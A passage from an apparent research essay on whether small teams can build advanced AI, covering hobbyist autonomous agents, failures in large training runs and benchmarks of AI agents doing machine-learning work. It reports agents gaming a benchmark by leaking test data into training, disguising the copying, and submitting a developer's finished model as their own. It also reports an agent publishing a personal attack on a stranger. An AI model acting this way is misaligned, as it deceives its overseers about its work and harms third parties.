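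| ChaosGPT, 2023 | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Set five goals and let it run | Two tweets to 19 followers at first | No clear record |
| Truth Terminal, 2024 | Fine-tuned 70B Llama | Chose its training data and controlled its wallet | Helped a joke token pass $500 million | Ayrey kept it going |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | Several, from different companies | Sent short messages, by the operator's account | A published attack on a volunteer | The operator shut it down on request |
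| DN42 scanner, 2026 | Not reported | Gave it a cloud account | A $6,531 bill | Ran for a day before the bill came to light |
| Seven business agents, 2026 | Seven leading models | Gave each one $300 and a computer | Spam, fake invoices and no revenue | The 72 hours ran out |

All of these agents use the same basic loop as Richards's. A program sends a model its goals and history, runs the command the model returns, and repeats. Memory has since moved into files the agent can edit, and scheduled reminders have replaced the user's keystroke.

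The models inside the loop are very different from those of 2023. Bottleneck Labs' first agent made 1,129 tool calls in a day and processed 320.7 million input tokens, about 284,000 per call. The standard version of GPT-4 in 2023 could take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, so Auto-GPT had to compress an agent's history into a short summary. If a single mistake had been fatal, an agent would have needed a 99.94% chance of getting each step right to have an even chance of completing 1,129 steps. The 2026 agents can run for this long because they are more reliable and recover from many of their mistakes.

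MJ Rathbun is a less pleasant example of the same point. ChaosGPT was told to manipulate people but managed only a slogan. Three years later, MJ Rathbun, an agent meant to fix bugs, researched a stranger, wrote a long personal attack on him and put it where his colleagues would see it. Stronger models in similar loops can do much more harm, as Anthropic, Meta and Google found in 2026 when their own models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests.

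Almost none of this improvement came from hobbyists. Steinberger's scaffold made agents more convenient and gave them more freedom, and scaffolds can raise scores on some tests, but the ability to write working code for two days came from the companies that trained the models. Of the three routes, these hobbyists are all taking the one of adapting somebody else's model, and most of them don't have a copy of it. Kahn's article quoted the investor Nathan Benaich, who expected that hobbyists might one day run such agents on free models as capable as GPT-4. That has since happened. Hobbyist agents have become more dangerous because better models became available, and further improvements in the models would make them more dangerous still, even if nobody improved the loop.

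### Stories without a denominator

These cases are a poor guide to how capable or dangerous the typical hobbyist agent is, because people hear about the strangest ones. If each agent did something newsworthy by pure luck once in every thousand days of running, the 27,000 agents on iLands would produce 27 such stories a day, even if the typical agent did nothing of interest that day.

Hidden human help makes the agents look more capable than they are. If a model writes one good post in ten and its owner publishes only the good ones, followers see a bot that always writes well. The owner plays the same role as a trained checker that picks the best of a model's maths answers.

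Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, shows how common this is. It became famous in early 2026 for its bots' apparently spontaneous discussions. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* says the site contained a huge amount of obviously human activity. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated humans posing as bots were behind 54% of the site's activity, though it is unclear whether that includes people who only told their agents what to post.

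The people who know most about an agent often have reasons to exaggerate its independence. Wen and Tang run platforms for autonomous agents. Running Unattended sells a $39 guide to its own methods. The agent MJ Rathbun behaved badly, and its operator could also benefit from the claim that it had acted alone.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because somebody who gets away with using an agent for fraud won't publicize it, and a victim may never learn that software was involved. Agents that do useful work don't get much coverage either. So the published cases probably overstate how independent hobbyist agents are and miss some of the harm people do with them.

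A better record would need to cover a fixed set of agents for a period chosen beforehand and include results for all of them, as the Bottleneck Labs report did. It would also need to include every message a human sent. Shambaugh could reconstruct 59 hours of MJ Rathbun's activity because GitHub makes such activity public, but he never saw the conversation between the agent and its operator, the only evidence that would have settled who was responsible.

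## What the logs of large training runs show about engineering skill

Nearly all of the hobbyist agents ran on models that large companies had trained. A builder who wants to train a competitive model from scratch needs compute and has to know what to do when training goes wrong. Research papers describe the method that finally worked and usually leave out most of the failures. Part of what's missing is tacit know-how, which people learn by doing and never fully write down, such as how to recognise from a graph why a run is failing. A few organisations have published their engineers' logs and post-mortems, which are the best evidence of how much of this know-how a builder needs.

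### How a training run goes wrong

Engineers mainly watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. An untrained model that treats 50,000 possible tokens as equally likely has a loss of −ln(1/50,000) ≈ 10.8. During training, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If it fell to 0.01 within a hundred steps, the model would be giving the right token a probability of about 99%, and ordinary text is far too unpredictable for that. An experienced engineer would immediately suspect that a bug was letting the model see the answers, while a beginner might think training was going well.

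A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss. The loss often soon returns to its earlier path. If it keeps climbing, the run has diverged, and the engineers have to restart from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the parameters and everything else needed to resume training.

Checkpoints also limit the damage from broken hardware. If something breaks every F hours on average and the program saves a checkpoint every T hours, each failure destroys about T/2 hours of work, so

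share of work lost ≈ T ÷ 2F

If a run fails every three hours, saving a checkpoint every hour wastes about 17% of the work, and saving one every ten minutes wastes about 3%. But saving too often also wastes time, because the checkpoints are enormous.

Large models don't fit on one chip. OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to match GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 GB at two bytes each. During training, the adjustments to the parameters take up another 350 GB, and two running averages per parameter, at four bytes each, add 1.4 TB. An A100, the Nvidia chip that Meta used, holds 80 GB, so storing all this takes at least 27 of them before any text is processed. The V100s that OpenAI used for GPT-3 held 32 GB, so OPT-175B would have needed at least 66 of those. Newer chips therefore make training easier to engineer, as well as cheaper, because the model is split across fewer of them.

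Engineers can give each chip a slice of the parameters and have the chips fetch one another's slices as needed. They can also divide each multiplication between several chips, which is called tensor parallelism. OPT-175B used both methods, and different groups of chips processed different text and then combined their adjustments to the parameters. Since the groups must wait for one another, a single broken machine can hold up a thousand chips.

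### OPT-175B

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a language model of the same name on 992 A100 GPUs between November 2021 and January 2022. The team took most of its settings from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, so it didn't have to work them out itself. The paper has 19 authors, and *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a forum post about the project's 114-page logbook, describes months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

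Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Because they replaced over 100 machines in all, they estimated that the run had also restarted automatically more than 70 times.

Meta's training run required about 4.3×10²³ FLOP. Each of its 992 chips reached up to 147 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed the run would have taken 34 days, but it took 63. A small group could just about afford the roughly $900,000 needed to rent H100s for that much computation, but delays like Meta's would raise the cost to about $1.6 million.

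The loss also diverged repeatedly. The team could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The hard part was choosing the checkpoint. The model's parameters were 16-bit numbers, a format in which very small values turn into zero. To prevent this, the software multiplied the loss by a scale factor, divided it out later, and lowered the factor whenever the numbers got too big. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to fall to zero while the numbers in the network's final layer rose sharply. They therefore adopted a rule that isn't in the GPT-3 paper, restarting from points where the factor was still at least 1 and the final layer's numbers were about to shrink.

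The team also tried other changes during the run. A tighter limit on the size of each adjustment helped early on. Training stopped making progress under a simpler procedure, so they switched back. Resetting the scale factor sometimes rescued the run.

When neither model was given worked examples, the finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the tasks compared and did worse on three. With examples, it generally did worse. So a large company with a published recipe took two hard months to produce a model that was at best about as good as OpenAI's from 2020.

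### Letting software handle the failures

Other teams had similar trouble. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, says that dozens of contributors spent a year preparing BLOOM, another open model about the size of GPT-3. BLOOM trained on 384 A100s for three and a half months, with frequent loss spikes. The engineers added an extra step near the model's input to keep its internal numbers in a stable range. In GLM-130B, a Chinese model from 2022, the spikes became more frequent as training went on, and only some recovered. Hugging Face says that nobody fully understands these instabilities still.

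Hardware failures have proved more manageable. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. Automation handled about 99% of them. The hardware also failed less often, once every 50,000 chip-hours, compared with about once every 14,000 on OPT-175B.

Outsiders can now learn how to recover from failures during training. Argonne National Laboratory's course *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) covers checkpointing and automatic restarts for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large language model. *Training Marin 32B* (2025), on the Google Open Source Blog, describes a run on Google's chips that recovered nearly automatically while its team worked mostly on other projects. Google has an interest in saying so, but the team's own records don't show anything like Meta's 35 manual restarts.

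Instability in the model is harder to handle automatically than hardware failure. A program can replace a broken machine without diagnosing the fault, but a run that diverges may diverge again from the same checkpoint unless someone makes the right change.

### Two bugs in SmolLM3

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 H100s for nearly a month. The team had trained several earlier models and ran more than 100 trial experiments for this one, but still had to start the training over twice.

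Within hours of the first launch, the number of tokens the system processed per second fell sharply. The engineers suspected the hardware and found that the drops coincided with delays in reading from disk. The 24 TB of training text had nearly filled the shared storage, which was moving files elsewhere during the run. The engineers copied the data onto each machine's own disks, but the drops continued and got sharper.

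They then ran the program on one machine at a time and saw the same drops on each, which ruled out faulty hardware. The run still differed from their successful trials only in its planned length. When they cut the plan from 3.2 million steps to 32,000, the drops shrank. The cause was the data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips. It was building an index that grew with the number of steps and used up memory. The engineers replaced it with the loader from their previous model.

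The new loader made the loss noisier. This reminded the team of a bug from a few years earlier, when their code had shuffled documents but not the passages inside a batch. They checked and found that the new loader was reading consecutive passages from the same document, so one long, low-quality file could fill an entire batch. Shuffling the passages beforehand took about an hour. A team that hadn't seen the earlier bug might have spent days looking for the problem.

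The other bug was much harder to see. After two days of smooth training and about a trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was scoring worse on tests than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage. The loss was falling and the scores were rising, but too slowly. The engineers had already tested the new design and data, so they turned to the training software. The older model had fitted on one chip, while SmolLM3 needed tensor parallelism across two. They had ruled out tensor parallelism as a problem because their 3-billion-parameter trials had also used it and the results had seemed reasonable.

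To check whether splitting the parameters across two chips had caused the poor scores, the engineers trained a smaller model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. A program generates the parameters' random starting values from a number called a seed. Both chips were using the same seed, so the two halves of the split parameters started out correlated. The engineers fixed this by adding each chip's number to the seed. They found the bug a day after noticing the poor scores, but they had to discard a trillion tokens of training.

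The Hugging Face team noticed that its model was underperforming only because it had saved checkpoints of an older model to compare with. A first-time builder who watched only the loss would probably have finished the run without learning that the model should have been better. Hugging Face advises asking the developers of a similar open model for their intermediate checkpoints, which would let a newcomer make the same comparison.

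| SmolLM3 | H100-hours | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 276,480 | $816,000 |
| Trial experiments | 115,200 | $340,000 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | $136,000 |
| Total | 437,760 | $1.29 million |

A small group could afford the main run but not the whole project. The table also leaves out salaries.

### Marin's loss spikes

Marin, an open research project at Stanford, publishes its training records, including its mistakes. In 2025 it trained a 32-billion-parameter model using a design that had worked well at 8 billion. The larger model's loss spiked often but kept recovering. When the team posted a graph of the loss online, some people said the run was doomed and others said it was probably fine. Even experienced people don't agree on what a graph like this means.

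The engineers had noticed that unusually large adjustments to the parameters came just before the spikes, so they tried to limit the adjustments. At about 56,000 steps they tightened the cap on the gradient, which is used to calculate each adjustment. At 72,000 they capped the adjustments themselves. They also set the program to skip steps that looked abnormal. These measures may have made the spikes milder but didn't stop them, and the team accidentally switched one of the measures off for a few thousand steps.

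At about 80,000 steps, the loss spiked and never fully recovered. The engineers went back to a checkpoint and rebuilt the record of recent adjustments, which kept training stable for a few thousand steps. They tried Muon, a different training procedure, which looked promising until the loss started rising.

The team eventually concluded that the problem was in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attention compares two tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers. If those numbers grow too large, the comparison becomes extreme, and a small change in the parameters can change the output drastically. A technique called QK-norm rescales both lists before multiplying them. The team added it to the half-trained model. The loss got worse at first, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and stopped spiking.

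Other developers had already reported that QK-norm prevents spikes. Marin's engineers knew this but left QK-norm out because the 8-billion-parameter run and larger trials had been stable without it. In an earlier account, Marin wrote that the team had been "too proud, too foolish to try" it. A newcomer who read the literature would have learned of the fix, and perhaps also found the same reasons to think it unnecessary.

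Two more problems appeared near the end. The model scored 22 points below the weakest comparison model on a test of school mathematics. The training data contained the test's questions in a different format, which made the model do badly on the usual one. The engineers had since corrected the program that prepared the data, but their cluster still held a copy from before the correction. Separately, a shuffling formula that used little compute had left related pieces of text close together. The team cleaned up the mathematics data, replaced the formula and repeated the last 1.07 trillion tokens. Repeating them on H100s would cost a little over $400,000.

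### A start-up's instincts and a small company's gamble

*Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* (Tay, 2024) describes doing this work without a large company's support. Tay had trained models at Google, where one run was accidentally left going for a month and never failed. At the start-up Reka, Tay and colleagues rented clusters with hundreds to thousands of chips from several providers. Some clusters were unusable and failed every few hours. Others took so long to save checkpoints that the program timed out. One provider accidentally deleted a checkpoint. The team could hardly tell in advance which clusters would be good, even when they came from the same provider.

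Reka also couldn't afford to test each decision at several sizes, as Google would have, so the team changed many things at once and relied on instinct. It matched GPT-3.5 in less than a year. Tay credits the team's success with so few experiments largely to the intuition its members had built up in their careers. This is the clearest description of tacit know-how in any of these accounts, and it also shows people taking that know-how from a large lab to a small one.

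Arcee AI was even closer to this kind of small builder. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* reports that the company had 30 people and just under $50 million in total capital. It spent about $20 million on Trinity Large and three smaller models, including salaries and data. Trinity Large is an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters that trained for 33 days.

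In Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues' *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the developers describe training on 2,048 of Nvidia's new B300 chips. Trinity Large is a mixture of experts, a model in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts. Each of its routed layers has 256 of these experts, and four of them process each token. The developers tracked how evenly the router shared out the work:

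overload = (busiest expert's load − average load) ÷ average load

The overload is 0 when the experts are perfectly balanced and would be 63 if one expert received every token. In the first few runs, the overload stayed stable for a while, then suddenly climbed as the router began sending too few tokens to some experts, and the loss stopped improving. The team lowered the learning rate and made two other small adjustments, each of which helped only temporarily.

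With little time left on the cluster, the developers made six changes at once. These included changing how the router balanced its load, using more precise numbers, and doubling the number of ordinary layers at the start of the model. Another change, a penalty meant to stop the model's outputs from growing too large, did nothing at first because a bug had set it to zero. The combination worked, and the final run had no loss spikes. Sirovatka and colleagues don't know which changes mattered, because they had no time to test them separately.

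Arcee's approach was the opposite of Hugging Face's advice to change one thing at a time. Hugging Face's careful experiments used more than 40% as much compute as its main run, and a company that has committed two fifths of its capital to one model may have to guess instead. If Arcee's guess had failed, it might well not have published a report. Small teams that run out of money halfway through seldom write up what happened, so the published successes make success look more likely than it is.

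Arcee also had a lot of outside help. The report credits seven people from Prime Intellect, which managed the chips, and 30 from DatologyAI, which prepared all the training text and generated over 8 trillion tokens of it. A small company can therefore buy some of the skill it lacks, as long as firms like these will sell it.

Training Trinity Large took about 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of the estimate for GPT-4. Its preview version scored 63% on GPQA Diamond, 12 points below OpenAI's o1, which was more than a year older. The developers had used most of their cluster time on the main run and had little left for the training that follows it. So a company of 30 people can complete a large run, but this company's model didn't get near the frontier.

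### Does publishing the failures spread the skill?

Hugging Face's experienced team lost about a week to a bad seed, and Marin's trained its model for 80,000 steps without a normalisation step that it turned out to need. This suggests that beginners would do much worse. But these mistakes and their fixes are now public, so beginners may be able to avoid repeating them.

Some direct evidence shows that people use this material. Arcee followed Marin's example when it wanted to switch on its output penalty halfway through the run. Marin's engineers had learned to skip abnormal steps from someone who knew how this was done for OLMo, another open model. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher with a single machine reproduced the main stages of training that turn a raw language model into a reasoning assistant. The work took weeks and relied mainly on Hugging Face's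 published recipe for SmolLM3. Meta hoped for this kind of use when it released the OPT-175B logbook, and said in *OPT-175B large language model applications* that the logbook could benefit newcomers to the field.

Free software now also contains some of the know-how. Megatron-LM, the older standard program for large runs, has 93,000 lines of core code and is hard for beginners to change. TorchTitan, which Arcee adapted, has 7,000 lines. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough compute could now train a model like Llama 3. Its own team is unusually experienced, so the estimate probably applies to experts.

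Training has also become more predictable. In spring 2026, Marin announced in advance that a new model would reach a loss of 2.252. The run used 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $200,000 in H100 time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the result was slightly better than predicted. With such a forecast, a builder can tell much sooner when something is wrong, even without an expert's ability to read a loss curve.

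Still, a published fix helps most when the new model's design resembles the one that failed. Trinity Large used QK-norm from the start but had trouble with its router instead. Frontier labs publish much less about their failures, so a small builder who got close to their scale would have to rediscover many of the solutions. Some problems also recur in new forms. SmolLM3, Marin and Trinity Large all had trouble with related text bunching together in batches, although Hugging Face had dealt with a version of this problem years before.

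### How much of this does a small run need?

Most of the problems in these logs come from using many chips for a long time. Multiplying each budget's chip-hours by the failure rates of Meta's two runs gives a rough estimate of how many hardware failures a small builder would have to deal with.

| Builder | H100-hours at $2.95 | Failures at Llama 3's rate | Failures at OPT-175B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
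| Individual | 3,400 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| Small group | 340,000 | 7 | 24 |
| Small company | 6.8 million | 140 | 470 |

An individual will probably never have a training run interrupted by a failure. A small group could restart its run by hand after each failure, though a bad cluster like the ones Tay describes might fail far more often. A small company needs to automate restarts.

Small models are also less prone to instability. Hugging Face finds that their loss rarely spikes when they are trained with good data and cautious learning rates. A model that fits on one chip also can't have SmolLM3's seed bug. Fine-tuning a released model avoids pretraining, the long and fragile part, altogether. It still takes skill to prepare good data and test the result honestly. Both skills matter a great deal, but people can practise them cheaply because each attempt takes hours or days.

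Engineering skill, as well as cost, remains a serious obstacle for a builder who wants to compete with the frontier labs. No public log shows a team of 30 running anything like 16,000 chips, and mistakes at that scale are too expensive for a builder to learn by making many of them.

The cheap brain-like method that Byrnes expects would need a different kind of skill. Ten H100s running for two weeks would rarely break down, so the builder could ignore nearly everything Meta learned about restarts. But nobody has seen a healthy training curve for such a method, and Byrnes expects it to look useless for years. A builder who got poor results would have no older model to compare them with and no easy way to tell a bug from a bad idea.

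## Tests of whether AI assistants can supply missing engineering skill

A builder who lacks the skills shown in these logs could hire people who have them, or try to get the same help from an AI model for a few dollars an hour. Researchers have tested AI help in two ways. Some gave AI agents machine-learning tasks to do on their own, and others compared people who had AI help with people who didn't.

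### Agents that fine-tune models by themselves

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a task much like a small builder's. Each agent had to raise a raw language model's score on a given test, using one H100 GPU for ten hours and internet access. The models had up to 4 billion parameters, and the agents got no starter code or training data. The researchers compared the agents' models with the finished versions that the original developers had released.

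*TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, has newer scores for one of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

| Who did the fine-tuning | Function calling | Creative writing | School maths | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 84.0% | 49.2% | 82.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 13.6% | 75.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0% | 37.2% | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 28.5% | 76.4% | 30.3% |
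| Nobody (raw model) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 21.1% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the raw Qwen3-4B model and Alibaba's version. In March the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had closed 36% of the gap across all four models. Its average score was 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official versions and 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an agent from September 2025. The 79% and 36% figures aren't strictly comparable, because Qwen3-4B may be easier to improve than the other three models, but progress has clearly been fast.

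The early gains are less impressive than they look, because raw models fail many of these questions by answering in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues got an average score of 18.1% without any training, by showing the raw models a few worked examples. They expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily and further gains to be much harder. The agents also had a narrower job than Alibaba's engineers, since each run aimed at a single test, while Alibaba's model has to perform well on many tasks.

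In one log, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. Its first training run used 203,000 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing configuration file that had stopped the trained model from loading, and trained again on 30,000. The score rose from zero to 37%, at a cost of $4.62 in model fees and about $28 in chip time. A beginner could have got stuck at any of these steps, but each problem caused an obvious failure, unlike SmolLM3's bad seed.

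Agents also cheated, and a hobbyist who couldn't check their work would have mistaken the resulting scores for successful training. An AI judge reviewing 84 runs by Opus 4.6 flagged it 12 times for putting test material into the training data. In one case the agent had renamed the functions in copied questions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to fine-tune one model and submitted Alibaba's finished version instead.

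### Agents against experienced researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compared agents with people directly. They chose ten faults that public tests can measure, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 (an H100 with more memory) and post the result where the other four could build on it. A separate program scored each method by

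gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, and also improved the models' scores on tests the agents had never seen.

The human group consisted of 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

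The contest was unfair, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a fair one. The people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best. The highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to be partly luck. A researcher who could run 150 experiments might have done as well, but would have cost $150 an hour, compared with $4 for an agent.

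For a small builder, the low cost matters more than who won. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, and 150 half-hour training runs take 75 chip-hours. An individual with $10,000 could pay for several searches like this.

An earlier Anthropic study suggests that methods found by AI agents may not carry over to larger models. Nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. After 800 hours of work and about $18,000, Anthropic reports, they had recovered 97% of the benefit of training on correct labels. But the best method made no significant difference to the company's production model, according to gentic.news (2026). The methods in Chen and colleagues' study did carry over to models up to 4.7 times as large, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

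### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy, who also wrote nanochat, released autoresearch, which lets an agent run training experiments unsupervised on one GPU. In the loop Noqta (2026) describes, the agent reads about 630 lines of training code, edits it to try a possible improvement, and trains a small model for five minutes. If the loss is lower than before, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else.

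Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in about two days and found 20 improvements that together made training 11% faster. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, so the agent found improvements that an expert had missed. At $2.95 an hour, 700 five-minute runs cost about $170. Rank and colleagues report that, as recently as 2025, the best agents could recover only 46% of the human speedup on a benchmark based on the NanoGPT speedrun, even with hints.

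Some of the 20 improvements could be flukes. If a useless change had a one-in-forty chance of looking helpful, 700 useless changes would produce about 17 false discoveries. The 11% is better evidence because it measures all the changes together. Flukes were also a problem for a hobbyist who ran autoresearch on a laptop GPU. The New Guard reports that the agent eventually found its own analysis statistically meaningless, then made a discovery worth more than the previous 60 experiments combined.

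Karpathy says an agent swarm can "autoresearch" any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). That condition excludes many questions an AGI builder would want to answer, such as whether a design that looks poor today would do well with a thousand times the compute.

### Where the benchmarks started

Older agents worked quickly but gained less than human experts from extra time. In *RE-Bench* (2024), the evaluation group METR tested agents and 61 human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems that ran on at most eight H100s. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents.

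OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch on a single modest GPU. The papers' authors helped write the marking schemes. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 27%, while people with doctoral training in the field reached 41% after 48 hours. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a version of PaperBench that marks only the code, and stopped agents after one hour because they hardly improved after that. By contrast, the agents in Chen and colleagues' study took well over an hour to beat the best human ideas on most faults, and often kept improving long afterwards.

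### Choosing what to try

The tests so far mostly measure execution, which is the ability to get a chosen experiment to work. Only a few measure research judgement, the ability to choose an experiment worth running, and agents are much weaker on those.

Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (August 2026), gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would do so 77% of the time. The test has only 92 pairs, and random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely better than guessing.

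Some of the models' mistakes were crude. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on that.

People aren't very good at this task either. Before the researchers discussed their ratings, they agreed only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs where one researcher felt confident after a discussion and saw a large difference in quality. It also measures agreement between experts, who might all be wrong about which project would succeed. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, came closer to measuring outcomes by asking models which papers would gain citations fastest. Models were bad at that too, though the test's developers suspect that citations are a poor measure of research quality.

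Chen and colleagues' result seems to point the other way. They started 30 runs from human researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets of runs did about equally well. So on these tasks the agents didn't need an experienced person to tell them where to start.

I think the two results are compatible, because cheap feedback can replace judgement. An agent that can test 150 methods doesn't need to know in advance which will work. The expected price of a success is

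cost per success = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

In Karpathy's run, each attempt cost about 25 cents of chip time and one in 35 succeeded, so each improvement cost less than $9. If each attempt cost as much as SmolLM3's $816,000 main training run, one success at the same rate would cost about $29 million. A small group can afford one attempt of that size, so it needs to choose carefully what to try. Developers reduce the expense by testing ideas on small models first, but they then have to judge which results will hold for larger models.

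The newest models seem to have a similar weakness in ordinary work. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that six models, including those two, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as brilliant at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants. He finds the model most useful when someone sets up the task so that it requires no wisdom. A beginner may not know how to set up tasks that way, though a skilled engineer can.

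### People with AI help

An individual or small team would probably work alongside an AI model rather than leave it to work alone. METR (2026) has run two trials of this way of working with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time taken when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
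|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2025, new recruits | 47 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| February to June 2025 | 16 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks the real speedup is probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot.

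Even a clear result from these trials would be limited evidence about small builders. The programmers had a median of ten years' experience and knew their own projects well, so they needed help saving time rather than help with tasks that a beginner can't do at all.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The groups had almost the same prior experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without), but so few finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks.

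I don't think this result carries over well to software. A novice in a laboratory has to pipette accurately and keep cells alive, and a chatbot can't do either. A training run consists almost entirely of text, so an agent can write the code, read the error message and try again without the novice's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could do at a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The biggest difference was on a coding task, where the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. The models in the laboratory trial also date from mid-2025, before most of the progress on PostTrainBench.

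Large training runs share some of the difficulties of laboratory work. A mistake can take days to show up, as one did in SmolLM3's training, and a beginner who gets bad advice about a cluster can't test it cheaply.

### Who gains more?

AI help adds the most for people who have chips but lack the skill to use them. Suppose a small group with $1 million spends half on agents at $4 an hour and half on H100s. It can keep 14 agents working day and night for a year, with slightly more than one chip each. The same number of hours from people at $150 an hour would cost nearly $19 million. If the agents can do the work, the group gets a staff it couldn't otherwise afford. A frontier lab would gain less because it already employs hundreds of good engineers.

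But a lab can give its agents far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to give 100,000 agents 17 chips each, although the company needs most of them for other things. Labs can also have agents work on models that nobody else has. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten faults in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full alignment training.

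The labs' lead in agent quality looks smaller. Kimi K3, an open model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 at fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, and would have done better if it had not scored zero on function calling. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that better scaffolds have raised scores on PostTrainBench. It also generates practice tasks that developers can use to train models to do post-training. If the developers of open models do this, small builders who download those models will get the skill too.

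I expect agents to narrow the gap in engineering skill between small builders and large labs, but also to increase the labs' lead in how many ideas they can test. Agents would help a small builder most with adapting a released model, because the experiments are short, the results are easy to score and a beginner mainly lacks skill. They would help much less with training a competitive model from scratch, because the chips would still cost too much. No agent in these tests had to keep thousands of chips running for weeks, so it is unclear whether one could have rescued a run like Trinity Large. A builder looking for Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm could afford plenty of agents, but would have no score for them to improve until the method was nearly working.

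## Small teams behind landmark machine-learning advances before 2023

Small teams with cheap equipment made several of machine learning's most important discoveries. This record is the main historical evidence that someone outside the frontier labs could find the much cheaper method that Byrnes expects, and its strength depends on how much those teams did on their own.

### AlexNet

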